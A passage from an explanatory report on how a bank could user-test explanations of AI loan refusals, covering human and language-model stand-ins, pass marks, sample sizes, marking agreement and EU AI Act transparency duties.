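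Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If people decide about 70% of cases correctly, the researchers need roughly 1,800 decisions per condition to measure a difference from the control condition to within 3 percentage points. With 12 conditions and 24 decisions per person, they need about 900 people in the second group, and somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A bank could not spare 900 loan officers, so the participants would have to be lay people with a task they can do. The researchers could then give real officers the explanations on which the measures disagreed most. They would also need to repeat the experiment with at least one very different task, since a measure that predicts good decisions about loans might not predict good decisions about X-rays.

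## Whether stand-ins answer as the intended users would

Even with good questions, a bank can be misled if the people or models answering them don't respond as its applicants or loan officers would. Whether their answers match depends partly on what counts as the same response.

### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose the bank tests three versions of its refusal letter by asking readers which change would have got the loan approved. It has decided that a version passes if at least 70% of readers answer correctly. These are invented results for refused applicants and three kinds of stand-in:

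| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C | Average | Agrees with applicants on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 80% | 72% | 58% | 70% | |
| Online participants | 60% | 72% | 78% | 70% | The average only |
| Students | 95% | 88% | 75% | 86% | The ranking only |
| Language model | 84% | 90% | 66% | 80% | Which letters pass |

The online participants have the right average, but relying on them would lead the bank to choose the worst letter. Relying on the students would lead it to choose the best letter, but also to pass letter C, which 42% of applicants misunderstand. The language model correctly fails letter C but ranks B above A.

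To choose between letters, a bank needs stand-ins who rank them as applicants would. To approve a single letter, it needs stand-ins who pass and fail the same letters as applicants. To report how many applicants understand a letter, it needs stand-ins whose scores match those of applicants. Agreement of one kind is weak evidence of the others. Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with people only by how they ranked explanations, so their results don't show whether a model would pass the same letters as applicants.

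### The same explanations, two groups of people

Few researchers have tested the same explanations on groups with different knowledge. Ford and Keane (2022) noted in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that very few studies considered expertise. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reported that knowledge of how users' characteristics matter was still limited.

Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute for testing both groups on the same system. The lay participants in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) did not trust an AI significantly more when they could interpret it, whereas data scientists in an earlier study trusted interpretability tools too much. But the two groups worked with different systems, so the difference may have little to do with expertise.

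*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American students from an AI course with 83 people from Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched three robots fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in words, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers from its decision program. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed.

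Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, but they disagreed about the other two. People without AI training had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. The students also considered the robot with the numbers more intelligent than the announcing robot, although nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

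A developer who tested only on AI students would therefore choose the same winner as one who tested on the public, but might wrongly keep the numbers as a second choice. The agreement on the winner is also uncertain, because the people without AI training significantly preferred reasons to announcements only for friendliness. The groups came from different places, a university and a website for paid tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

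Knowledge of the subject seems to change what makes people trust a model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), 22 computer science students and 22 doctors decided whether to recommend various image classifiers. They saw explanations that each highlighted part of the image, either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant. Each explanation had a very high or very low score for its faithfulness to the model.

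One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, which doctors know how to do. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only to the students. A third task was also about butterflies, and they taught it to both groups.

People who knew the subject rated a model 0.95 to 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend), when the highlight was where they expected it. The faithfulness score did not significantly affect their ratings. People who didn't know the subject tended to go by the faithfulness score, although only one of four comparisons was significant. The pattern depended on knowledge of the subject rather than profession. When only the students had learned about the butterflies, they judged like experts and the doctors judged like lay people.

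Loan officers may likewise trust an explanation because it fits what they know about lending, even if it misrepresents the model, and testing lay stand-ins would not reveal this. The finding about lay people is harder to apply because real explanations rarely come with a faithfulness score. The groups were small, and the analysis left out experts who misclassified any of the four images and lay people who classified any correctly.

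A third comparison, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), measured the decisions of 222 physicians who were given chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The advice came with or without a marking that showed where the problem was. The marking improved accuracy by 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.41% among radiologists, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

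Using the other physicians as stand-ins for radiologists would have given the same direction of effect for the marking but a different answer on whether the effect was significant. This doesn't establish that the groups differ, because the researchers tested each group's gain separately and not the difference between the two gains. The advice was also correct in every case, so the experiment can't show how either group would have handled a misleading marking.

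The remaining evidence is thinner:

- Ford and Keane showed 96 people an AI's classifications of handwritten digits. When the digits came from an unfamiliar Indian script, people's response times changed, as did their views of how correct and helpful the system was.
- In an experiment by Zöller and colleagues, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes, 36 people with varied expertise used a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better.
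- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), familiarity with the claims that an AI was assessing mostly made no difference to how people judged its explanations. But people had full knowledge of a claim only 2.5% of the time, so this says little about experts.

Ehsan and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Gaube and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the system's output, so their studies are evidence about preferences, trust and diagnoses, but not about whether a trainee's score on a prediction test would match a loan officer's.

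### When a language model already knows the answer

A person standing in for a loan officer may know too little about lending, while a language model can be a misleading stand-in because it has too much knowledge. In the ConSim test, one language model predicts another model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a critical follow-up published in September 2026 by two of the ConSim researchers and their colleagues, broadly confirmed ConSim's ranking of explanation methods. It then examined whether the predicting model needed the explanations at all.

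The predictor saw a short text and had to predict how a classifier had labelled it, for example by profession or emotion. The classifier was wrong about half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the label names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour.

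Even a predictor that matches the classifier whenever the classifier is right must also match at least 40% of its errors to score 0.7:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The predictor had no information about this classifier. It was presumably labelling the texts itself and making many of the same mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both models.

Explanations added little to this. The researchers tried lists of concepts, feature attributions and written reasons. Three of the four predictors improved slightly, but the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

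Explanations of very different quality could also get the same score. Two methods scored 0.712 when explaining the "dentist" label of a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One linked the label to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other showed only that academic words such as "Professor" counted against it.

An explicit instruction to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores, so a tester can't assume that the similar instruction Hong and Roth gave their human participants will work on a language model.

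ConSim had tried to solve this problem by hiding the names of the labels, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". To test this, the researchers invented an explanation that only gives the label's name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and contains no information about how the classifier works. It scored higher than all the real concept-based methods, because it let the predictor work out what the hidden labels meant and then classify the biographies itself. Removing the label names from the explanations would not be enough to prevent this, since a synonym can give the same clue.

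The researchers make five recommendations:

1. Include more of the classifier's errors than would occur naturally.
2. Add an empty explanation that only gives away the hidden labels, to check that the ranking favours meaningful explanations.
3. Use several predictors, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
4. Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
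5. Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't solve from what it already knows.

Tests of the bank's letters could have the same problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about lending and could predict many refusals without the letter, so a letter that would help a real applicant might seem to add nothing. People also use common sense on prediction tests, but few applicants have that much background knowledge about lending.

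All the predictors were small by the standards of 2026, with at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they answered without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one. The experiments included no people, so they show why a model's score can mislead, but they don't measure how far that score is from a person's.

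### A simulated participant and 30 people

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, June 2026) reports almost the same experiment run with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with people. The experiment was about writing rather than explanations, but it shows that a simulation and a human study can lead to opposite decisions.

A system summarised Wikipedia articles, and the participant edited each summary to suit an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. Two versions of the system tried to learn the participant's preferences from the edits, and a third did not. If the learning worked, later summaries would need less editing.

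When GPT-4o was the participant, both learning versions outperformed the third version after a single article and then stopped improving. When people took part, one learning version brought no significant improvement. The other brought a significant improvement, but the people using it had mostly deleted sentences without rewriting anything, so Gröner and Chiou suspected fatigue and did not trust the result. They concluded from the human experiment that learning wasn't worth the extra computation, although it had seemed worthwhile in the simulation.

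GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to learn. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. It also rewrote summaries that were already suitable, unless the researchers first asked it whether the summary needed changes. A bank that simulates applicants could similarly first ask whether the applicant would act on a letter at all, because a real applicant may read it and do nothing.

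The human data in this comparison are weak. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, 64 of whom finished. They excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people in three groups of 8 to 13, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The exclusions also removed some of the people who had behaved least like GPT-4o, although they report that looser rules did not significantly change their conclusions. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may imitate people better.

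### Objections to replacing participants

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that the case for replacing participants with language models rests on six fallacies:

- Treating the prediction of text as if it were human intelligence.
- Assuming that a model represents the average person, when developers train models to be more accurate and helpful than average.
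- Inferring from similar answers that models and people arrive at them in the same way.
- Attributing human qualities such as beliefs and intentions to a model.
- Treating an identity, such as "a widow aged 60", as if it came with a fixed set of views.
- Using a model as a primary source about people instead of checking its answers against human data.

These assumptions don't all matter equally for testing an explanation. A language model can stand in for the bank's applicants without having beliefs or thinking as they do, as long as it responds to the letters as they would. The assumption about the average person is more damaging, because the applicants most likely to misunderstand the letter are very unlike a careful, knowledgeable and tireless reader.

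Telling the model to play such an applicant may not make it answer as one would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models answered questions as members of various demographic groups. Their answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected of a group than to what its own members said.

The problems are greater in interviews. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 experienced interviewers recreate interviews from their own research with a language model as the participant. At first, the interviewers were surprised by how closely its stories resembled those of their real participants. After several more questions, they noticed that the answers lacked context and the feel of lived experience, and they could not tell whose point of view the answers represented.

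The interviewers also worried that their own assumptions would have more influence on the answers, that the people the model imitated could not consent or refuse, and that some communities' views would disappear. They feared, too, that simulated interviews would discredit interviewing as a method. Kapania and colleagues held these sessions in spring 2024. Newer models may tell more convincing stories, but that wouldn't solve the problem of consent and could make missing views harder to notice.

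Many researchers who use simulations reply that they don't want to replace participants. Kenny and colleagues intend models to complement user testing. Hazra and colleagues' tool uses a model's output as evidence that questions are badly worded before people answer them. They point out that a simulated interview treats the output itself as the finding. Even Gröner and Chiou found their simulation useful for planning, since it let them halve the number of articles and drop some conditions before recruiting anyone.

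These replies are reasonable as long as people take part afterwards. But if the bank uses a model to discard 17 of its 20 draft letters and tests the remaining three on applicants, the model has replaced the applicants in testing the discarded 17.

### When simulated answers count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways to use simulated answers. In the first, researchers compare a model's answers with people's in one setting, then rely on the model alone in similar settings. This supports firm conclusions only if the test material was not in the model's training data and the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. A model trained on the test material might repeat human answers from memory and do worse on anything new. To see why the errors matter, suppose a bank uses a model to rate letters with and without a counterfactual explanation. If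 the model overrates the letters with one and underrates the others, the bank may choose the wrong letter even though the model's errors average out to zero.

Stand-ins that usually answer as the intended users would can still produce misleading results. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

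The second condition applies to human stand-ins too. For example, trainees who especially like letters that define technical terms may mislead the bank about which letter is best.

Models also tend to show effects that people don't. Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments on language models, which reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But among effects that had not been significant in people, up to 83% were significant in the models. A bank could easily conclude from a simulation that a new sentence improves its letter when the sentence makes no difference to applicants. For studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%, so simulations may be a poor guide to how people would react to a lending decision that may be discriminatory.

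The second use is to choose which designs to test on people with the help of a model. This doesn't require the same guarantees, since the final results come from people, but it works best when the differences between designs are large. In four experiments by Manning and colleagues, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

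In the third use, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, researchers question some people and use the model to make the result more precise. One version calculates the average as follows:

corrected average = *H* − λ × (*M*₁ − *M*₂)

Here *H* is the average of the people's answers, *M*₁ is the average of the model's predictions for the same people, and *M*₂ is the average of its predictions for a much larger group. The researchers set λ, the weight given to the model's predictions, to make the estimate as precise as possible.

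Suppose 100 applicants average 6.0 out of 10 on a test about the letter. From their profiles, the model predicts an average of 7.5 for them and 7.1 for 2,000 other applicants. If λ is 1, the corrected average is 6.0 − (7.5 − 7.1) = 5.6. The model's scores are far too high, but the correction uses only the difference between the two predictions, which suggests that these 100 applicants understand the letter slightly better than the others. If λ is 0, the predictions have no effect and the average stays at 6.0. The method assumes that both groups come from the same population and that the model wasn't trained on data from either.

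So far, adding simulated answers to human ones has made results only modestly more precise. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which made the results about as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have. At a similar rate, adding simulated answers to those of the bank's 100 applicants would make the results about as precise as questioning 113 applicants. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who have questioned enough people to measure a model's errors may no longer need the model.

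### A study for one system

A bank can test for itself whether stand-ins will work, because no general result can establish this for a particular bank. It would need perhaps six letters that it has never published, ranging from good to poor and including one with no explanation. It would set a pass mark in advance, randomly assign both refused applicants and stand-ins to the letters, and ask both groups the same questions. Then it would compare the two groups' scores, the ranking of the letters, and which letters pass.

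If the stand-in is a language model, the bank could adapt the design of *PRISM-X* (2026), which paired each human participant with a simulated user that had the same profile. In one condition, the simulated user ranked conversations that the person had held with four models. In the other, which is closer to real use, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. A simulated applicant could likewise ask its own questions about the letter instead of reading a real applicant's exchange with the bank. The bank should use older letters to decide how to word its prompts, because otherwise it may choose wording that happens to fit these six.

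Stand-ins can match applicants well overall but match some of them poorly. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones. Its researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of age group and country or dialect, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The bank could similarly compare stand-ins with applicants separately by age and first language.

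Researchers also need to measure how well applicants agree with each other. They can split the applicants into two random halves and compare the halves' rankings. If those rankings correlate at only 0.6, stand-ins whose rankings correlate at 0.6 with either half's have done about as well as other applicants would.

If about 70% of applicants answer correctly, testing each letter on 80 applicants would give its score a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Two letters' scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing six letters would take 480 refused applicants, which is feasible for a large lender but not a small one. A bank with six loan officers can question all of them about the officers' display, so it hardly needs such a study there.

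The study is worthwhile only if the bank will test many more letters, because it will already have the applicants' answers for these six. If the stand-ins rank the letters correctly but pass too many, the bank can use them to choose between future drafts and then test the best one on applicants. This would hold only for similar letters and applicants. If the stand-in is a language model, the bank should repeat at least part of the comparison whenever it changes versions.

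## What result should count as a pass

In the example of the three letters, the bank had set the pass mark at 70% of applicants answering correctly. At 75%, letter B would have failed on the same answers. The 2021 ISTQB criterion gives no figure, so each tester has to choose one or argue that the test doesn't need one.

The pass mark could be a fixed score, such as 80% correct. The bank can write it into a contract before anyone sees a result, and it is based on what applicants care about, whether they understand the letter. The bank can also use it to estimate harm. If the bank refuses 5,000 people a year, a mark of 80% means accepting that about 1,000 of them will misunderstand why.

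A fixed pass mark is a problem because scores depend heavily on the questions, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiment. A tester who needs 80% can probably get it by asking easier questions, so the mark means little unless everyone agrees on the questions when they set it. A mark can also be too high for the task. In Baer and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the people with perfectly correct explanations would have reached 80%.

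Another option is to require a measurable gain over the control condition. Asking easier questions then helps the tester less, because it raises both scores. But a letter that raises the score from 10% to 45% still leaves most applicants confused, despite the large gain. And if the reason for a refusal is obvious, a perfectly clear letter may produce no gain.

The last option is to set no pass mark, because the test is meant to find faults so that they can be fixed. People who test written information about medicines often do this.

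### What medicine leaflets can teach a bank

EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's package to reflect consultations with the patients it is for, so that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". According to Sherwood's *User test*, this means testing a proper mock-up of the leaflet with suitable users and writing a report for the regulator to assess. Participants have to find information, understand it and act on it. The requirement is still in use. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, refers companies to the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009). *Readability testing and bridging*, from Norway's agency, DMP, recommends structured interviews with potential users of the medicine.

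Finding, understanding and acting are also worth separating in a bank's test, because a failure at each needs a different fix. An applicant who can't find the reason for the refusal may need a better layout. One who finds it but can't explain it needs plainer wording, and one who can explain it but doesn't know what to do next needs more information.

Researchers often test such documents in rounds. For *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013), four rounds of ten members of the public tested a summary of how the European Medicines Agency had decided to approve a medicine. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* (Tong, 2021) reports a similar procedure for prescription labels. Forty people tried 12 labels for fictitious medicines, and the researchers revised the labels before 20 people tried the next seven. Participants had to find and understand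 the information on the labels and plan a schedule of doses from it.

Small rounds work because common faults show up quickly. If a share *p* of readers would stumble over a sentence, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testing ten people gives an 89% chance of seeing a fault that affects 20% of readers, but only a 40% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. Testing about 40 people raises the chance of seeing the rarer fault to 87%.

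Suppose the bank's draft letter contains the sentence "We could have approved your application with €6,000 of debt", and three of the first ten readers conclude that the applicant should pay off €6,000. This happens to be right because the applicant owes €12,000, but somebody who owes €15,000 would still have €3,000 too much debt after paying off that amount. The bank changes the sentence to "We could have approved your application with outstanding debts of no more than €6,000 in total" and shows it to ten new people. It also stops using the €12,000 case, because in a test with right answers, readers who made this mistake would be marked correct.

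Looking for faults has no clear stopping point, however, and it doesn't show how many applicants will understand the finished letter, because only the readers in the last round have seen the final wording. It therefore makes sense to look for faults while drafting, and then to require that the letter the bank intends to send both reach a fixed mark and produce a gain.

### The requirement and the number of readers

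Before recruiting anyone for the final test, the bank writes down three conditions:

- At least 80% of refused applicants who have the letter answer all four questions correctly. The whole 95% interval around the score has to lie at or above 80%.
- The gain over the control condition is at least 20 percentage points, again across the whole interval.
- No group that the bank named in advance has an interval lying entirely below 80%.

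A 95% interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. Wilson's formula for it works well even with small samples. If a share *p* of *n* readers answer correctly, the two ends of the interval are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
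| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 172 of 200 | 86% | 81% to 90% |

A score of 16 out of 20 or 160 out of 200 is not enough to prove that at least 80% of applicants understand the letter. With 20 readers, the bank would need a perfect score, which a letter that 95% of applicants understand would get only about a third of the time. With 200 readers, the bank needs at least 172 of them to answer correctly.

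A bank could ignore the interval and pass any letter that at least 16 of 20 readers understand. A letter that only 70% of applicants understand would then have a 24% chance of passing. If the bank tested the same letter on new people up to three times and stopped at the first pass, the chance would be 56%. The bank should therefore report every round, including failed ones, and any changes it made between rounds.

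The number of readers required depends on how far the bank expects the letter to exceed the mark. To have an 80% chance of proving that at least 80% of applicants understand it, the bank needs roughly this many readers:

| True share of applicants who understand | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| 82% | 3,070 |
| 85% | 470 |
| 88% | 175 |
| 90% | 110 |

Researchers call this a power analysis. Suppose the drafting rounds led the bank to expect about 88%. It therefore recruits 200 readers for the letter and 200 for the control condition.

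Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies of AI explanations, published between January 2012 and July 2022. In 194 of them (88%), the researchers did not justify their sample size, even though Peters and Carman accepted a limited budget as a justification. The 26 papers with a justification tended to have larger samples.

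Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers (68%) drew conclusions about users or people in general, and 127 of those had no justification for their sample size. They counted a paper among the 150 if it had a single broad sentence, even if its researchers were careful elsewhere, so the count partly reflects a habit of writing "users prefer" instead of "our participants preferred". They found no evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but this result was close to the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). When they left out papers that had not yet passed peer review, the papers with broader conclusions did have larger samples.

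Peters and Carman's finding about participants' backgrounds is more useful to a tester. Of 152 studies meant for lay users, 107 contained no sign that the researchers had asked participants about their technical knowledge, which can change how people respond to an explanation. Peters and Carman recommend that researchers justify their sample size, report participants' relevant background and state how far the results apply. The bank might write, "These results apply to people whom we refused a personal loan in spring 2026 and who agreed to take part." That excludes applicants who threw the invitation away, and they may well find letters harder to read.

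### Questions, answer key and markers

The bank invites people it refused in the past three months and randomly assigns them to a letter group or a control group. Everyone sees the same anonymised application, from someone who owed €15,000 and whom the model would have approved with debts of €6,000 or less. The letter group also sees the explanation, while the control group sees only the refusal. Using a single case means that everyone's answers can be marked against the same key, but nobody is reading about their own refusal. Participants keep the papers in front of them, as they would at home.

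| Question | Correct answer | Mistake that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What counted most against this application? | The existing debts | Blaming a low income |
| Would the bank have approved it with debts of €5,000? | Yes | Thinking that any debt leads to refusal |
| Would the bank have approved it with debts of €9,000? | No | Thinking that the applicant had to pay off €6,000 |
| What could the applicant do before applying again, and how much of it? | Pay off at least €9,000, or make another change with which the model approves the application | Giving advice that is too vague or would not be enough |

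The tester runs the model to get the answers about €5,000 and €9,000, and to check any unexpected suggestion in reply to the last question.

These questions test whether people understand the letter and can use it, which are only two of the qualities of a good explanation. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5. Participants rated the criteria separately for up to six uses of an explanation.

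| What the explanation is for | Highest-rated criterion | Average rating for being easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (specialists only) | Faithfulness | 3.94 |
| Judging what the system can do | Ease of understanding, level with two others | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with the system's help | Showing how certain the system is | 4.07 |
| Adjusting how one uses the system | Openness about the explanation's limits | 3.72 |
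| Learning about the subject | Consistency across similar cases | 4.19 |
| Auditing the model | Faithfulness | 3.60 |

A test for loan officers, who make decisions with the model's help, should therefore probably include a question about how certain the model is. A test for auditors should give comprehension less weight. None of the six uses quite fits the refused applicant, but openness about limits came second overall, and it matters for the letter because an applicant who reads "we could have approved your application" as a promise for next year may be disappointed. The bank could add a question to check for this misreading.

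Liao and colleagues' survey is only a rough guide. It records what people consider important, not what helps them, and the online workers rated only one system, which advised on investments. With 67 people, the differences between criteria ranked next to each other are often too small to be reliable.

The two open questions need human judgement, because people express the same idea in different words. Two people mark the answers independently, without knowing which group each answer came from. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

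κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose both markers accept 158 of the letter group's 200 answers to the last question and both reject 26. The first marker alone accepts ten more, and the second alone accepts six. They agree on 184 answers, or 92%. The first marker accepted 84% overall and the second 82%, so by chance they would have agreed on 0.84 × 0.82 + 0.16 × 0.18 = 71.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.72. Peters and Carman used the same measure when they classified papers, and obtained values from 0.71 to 0.90. They had two outsiders repeat the hardest classification for a quarter of the papers, and describe the values, 0.66 and 0.74, as substantial agreement.

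Even substantial agreement between markers can leave the verdict in doubt. Suppose all 16 readers with disputed answers got the other three questions right. Then 152 readers (76%) would have all four correct if the bank rejected every disputed answer, and 168 (84%) if it accepted them all. Some disputes may come from gaps in the answer key, such as not covering "pay off most of it". Before the final test, the markers should try the key on answers from the drafting rounds and fill such gaps. A third person, who also doesn't know which group each reader was in, can then settle any remaining disputes.

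### The verdict

The third marker accepts eight of the disputed answers, so 160 of the 200 people who had the letter answered every question correctly. In the control condition, 22 of 200 did, mostly by guessing that debts were the problem and advising the applicant to clear them all.

| Condition | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% understand the letter | 80%, with an interval from 74% to 85% | No |
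| Gain of at least 20 points | 69 points, with an interval from about 62 to 76 | Yes |
| No named group clearly below 80% | Second-language readers: 60%, with an interval from 46% to 72% | No |

The letter fails, although it would have passed easily if the bank had required only a gain. A gain was very likely, because people in the control condition had no way of knowing the €6,000 figure. Comparing the new letter with the one the bank sends now would be a harder test.

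The bank can use the wrong answers to revise the letter. Suppose 12 of the 20 second-language readers who failed took "outstanding debts" to mean overdue payments and advised the applicant to pay bills on time. The bank can replace the phrase with "everything you still owe" and test the revised letter on 200 new people. It can't combine their answers with those of the first 200, because the two groups will have read different versions.

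The first test did not prove the letter bad. The interval runs to 85%, so more than 80% of all refused applicants may understand it. The bank decided in advance to reject the letter unless the test showed that it met the mark, which is reasonable for a document people use to make decisions about their debts. For a minor change to a help page, the bank could instead reject the new version only if the whole interval lay below the mark.

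### A good average and a failing group

The score of 80% combined two very different results. Of the 150 people who read the letter in their first language, 130 (87%) understood it, with an interval from 80% to 91%. Of the 50 who read it in a second language, only 30 (60%) did. If the bank had reported only the average, it would have hidden this difference.

The average also depends on who takes part. A quarter of the participants were second-language readers. If such readers make up 40% of refused applicants, the expected average is 0.6 × 87% + 0.4 × 60%, or 76%. The bank should weight the groups by their real shares in the average and still report each group separately.

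The third condition can miss problems in small groups. Suppose six readers use a screen reader and three answer everything correctly. The interval runs from 19% to 81%, so this group would not trigger the condition even though half of its members failed. For a group of this size, the bank should investigate every failure as a possible fault. It should also choose which groups to compare before the test, because anyone who compares enough groups afterwards will find one that did badly by chance.

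The best letter can also differ between groups. Suppose first-language readers score 87% with the current letter and 84% with a simpler one, while second-language readers score 60% and 78%. If the bank can send only one letter, the simpler one is the better choice, because the first group loses 3 points and the second gains 18. If the two groups need incompatible letters, the bank can offer both and let applicants choose. Averaging the groups' preferences would be a poor solution because the result may suit neither group.

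### After the model changes

A pass applies only to the versions of the letter and the model that were tested. Suppose the bank retrains the model, and the applicant in the test would now need debts of €4,000 or less. The correct answer to the question about €5,000 changes from "yes" to "no", so anyone who understood the old letter would get it wrong.

How much of the test to repeat depends on what has changed. If the letter has the same sentences with new figures, people will probably understand it as well as before, so the bank can run the model again to update the answer key and check the letter on ten readers. If the new model often refuses people because they have been in their job only a short time, applicants will receive sentences that nobody has tested, and the bank needs a new final test. The bank should keep the questions, the answers and the model's version number together so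 that it can tell which case applies.

Retraining also affects people who have already received a letter. An applicant may spend a year reducing her debts to €6,000, only to find when she reapplies that the new model requires debts of no more than €4,000. A high score on the old test would only mean that more people had followed advice that was no longer enough. The letter should therefore give the date of the decision and explain that the bank's criteria may change.

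### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems are relevant here. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

Article 13 protects the organisations that use such a system, called "deployers" in the Act. According to activemind.legal's *Article 13*, providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must be "comprehensible to deployers". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product laws, partly because the technical standards were late.

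The official text of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets people such as the applicant ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Holistic AI's list of the Act's starting dates, *Article 113*, puts this right under the general date of 2 August 2026, and the 2026 changes did not postpone it.

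For now, the right may cover fewer people. If a high-risk system was already in use before the high-risk rules take effect, the amended Act applies to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this provision also limits Article 86, so a bank with an older loan model might have no duty under that article until it significantly redesigns the model. Courts may read the provision differently.

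Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a ruling under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. An algorithm had judged a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice required the company to explain the procedure and principles behind the result in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". For some loan refusals, the GDPR will therefore matter more than the AI Act.

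Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires anyone to question users. A provider must write instructions that deployers can comprehend, and a bank must give a clear explanation, but the articles don't specify how either would show that it had done so. The rule for medicine leaflets is stricter because it requires consulting patients.

The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. These could fill the gap by recommending tests with users. BEUC has asked for guidelines on Article 86 too, to make companies offer explanations without being asked and to ensure that an explanation helps people recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. Its recommendations don't include testing explanations on consumers, which is a pity, because a company's lawyers are poor judges of what a refused applicant will find clear.

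A bank may still have good reason to run the test. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026, and advises companies to make their documentation strong enough to withstand them. Evidence that most applicants understood the letter, with the questions and the failures attached, would be more persuasive than the bank's assurance that the letter is clear.

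### Understood but untrue

A letter that blames the debts when the real cause is a poor postcode could still do well on this test. Taking the answer key from the model instead of the letter only partly prevents this. The postcode might have lowered the score the most, yet the model might still have approved the application once the debts fell to €6,000. Readers would then correctly answer the questions about €5,000, €9,000 and what to do next, but still be wrong about why the bank refused the loan.

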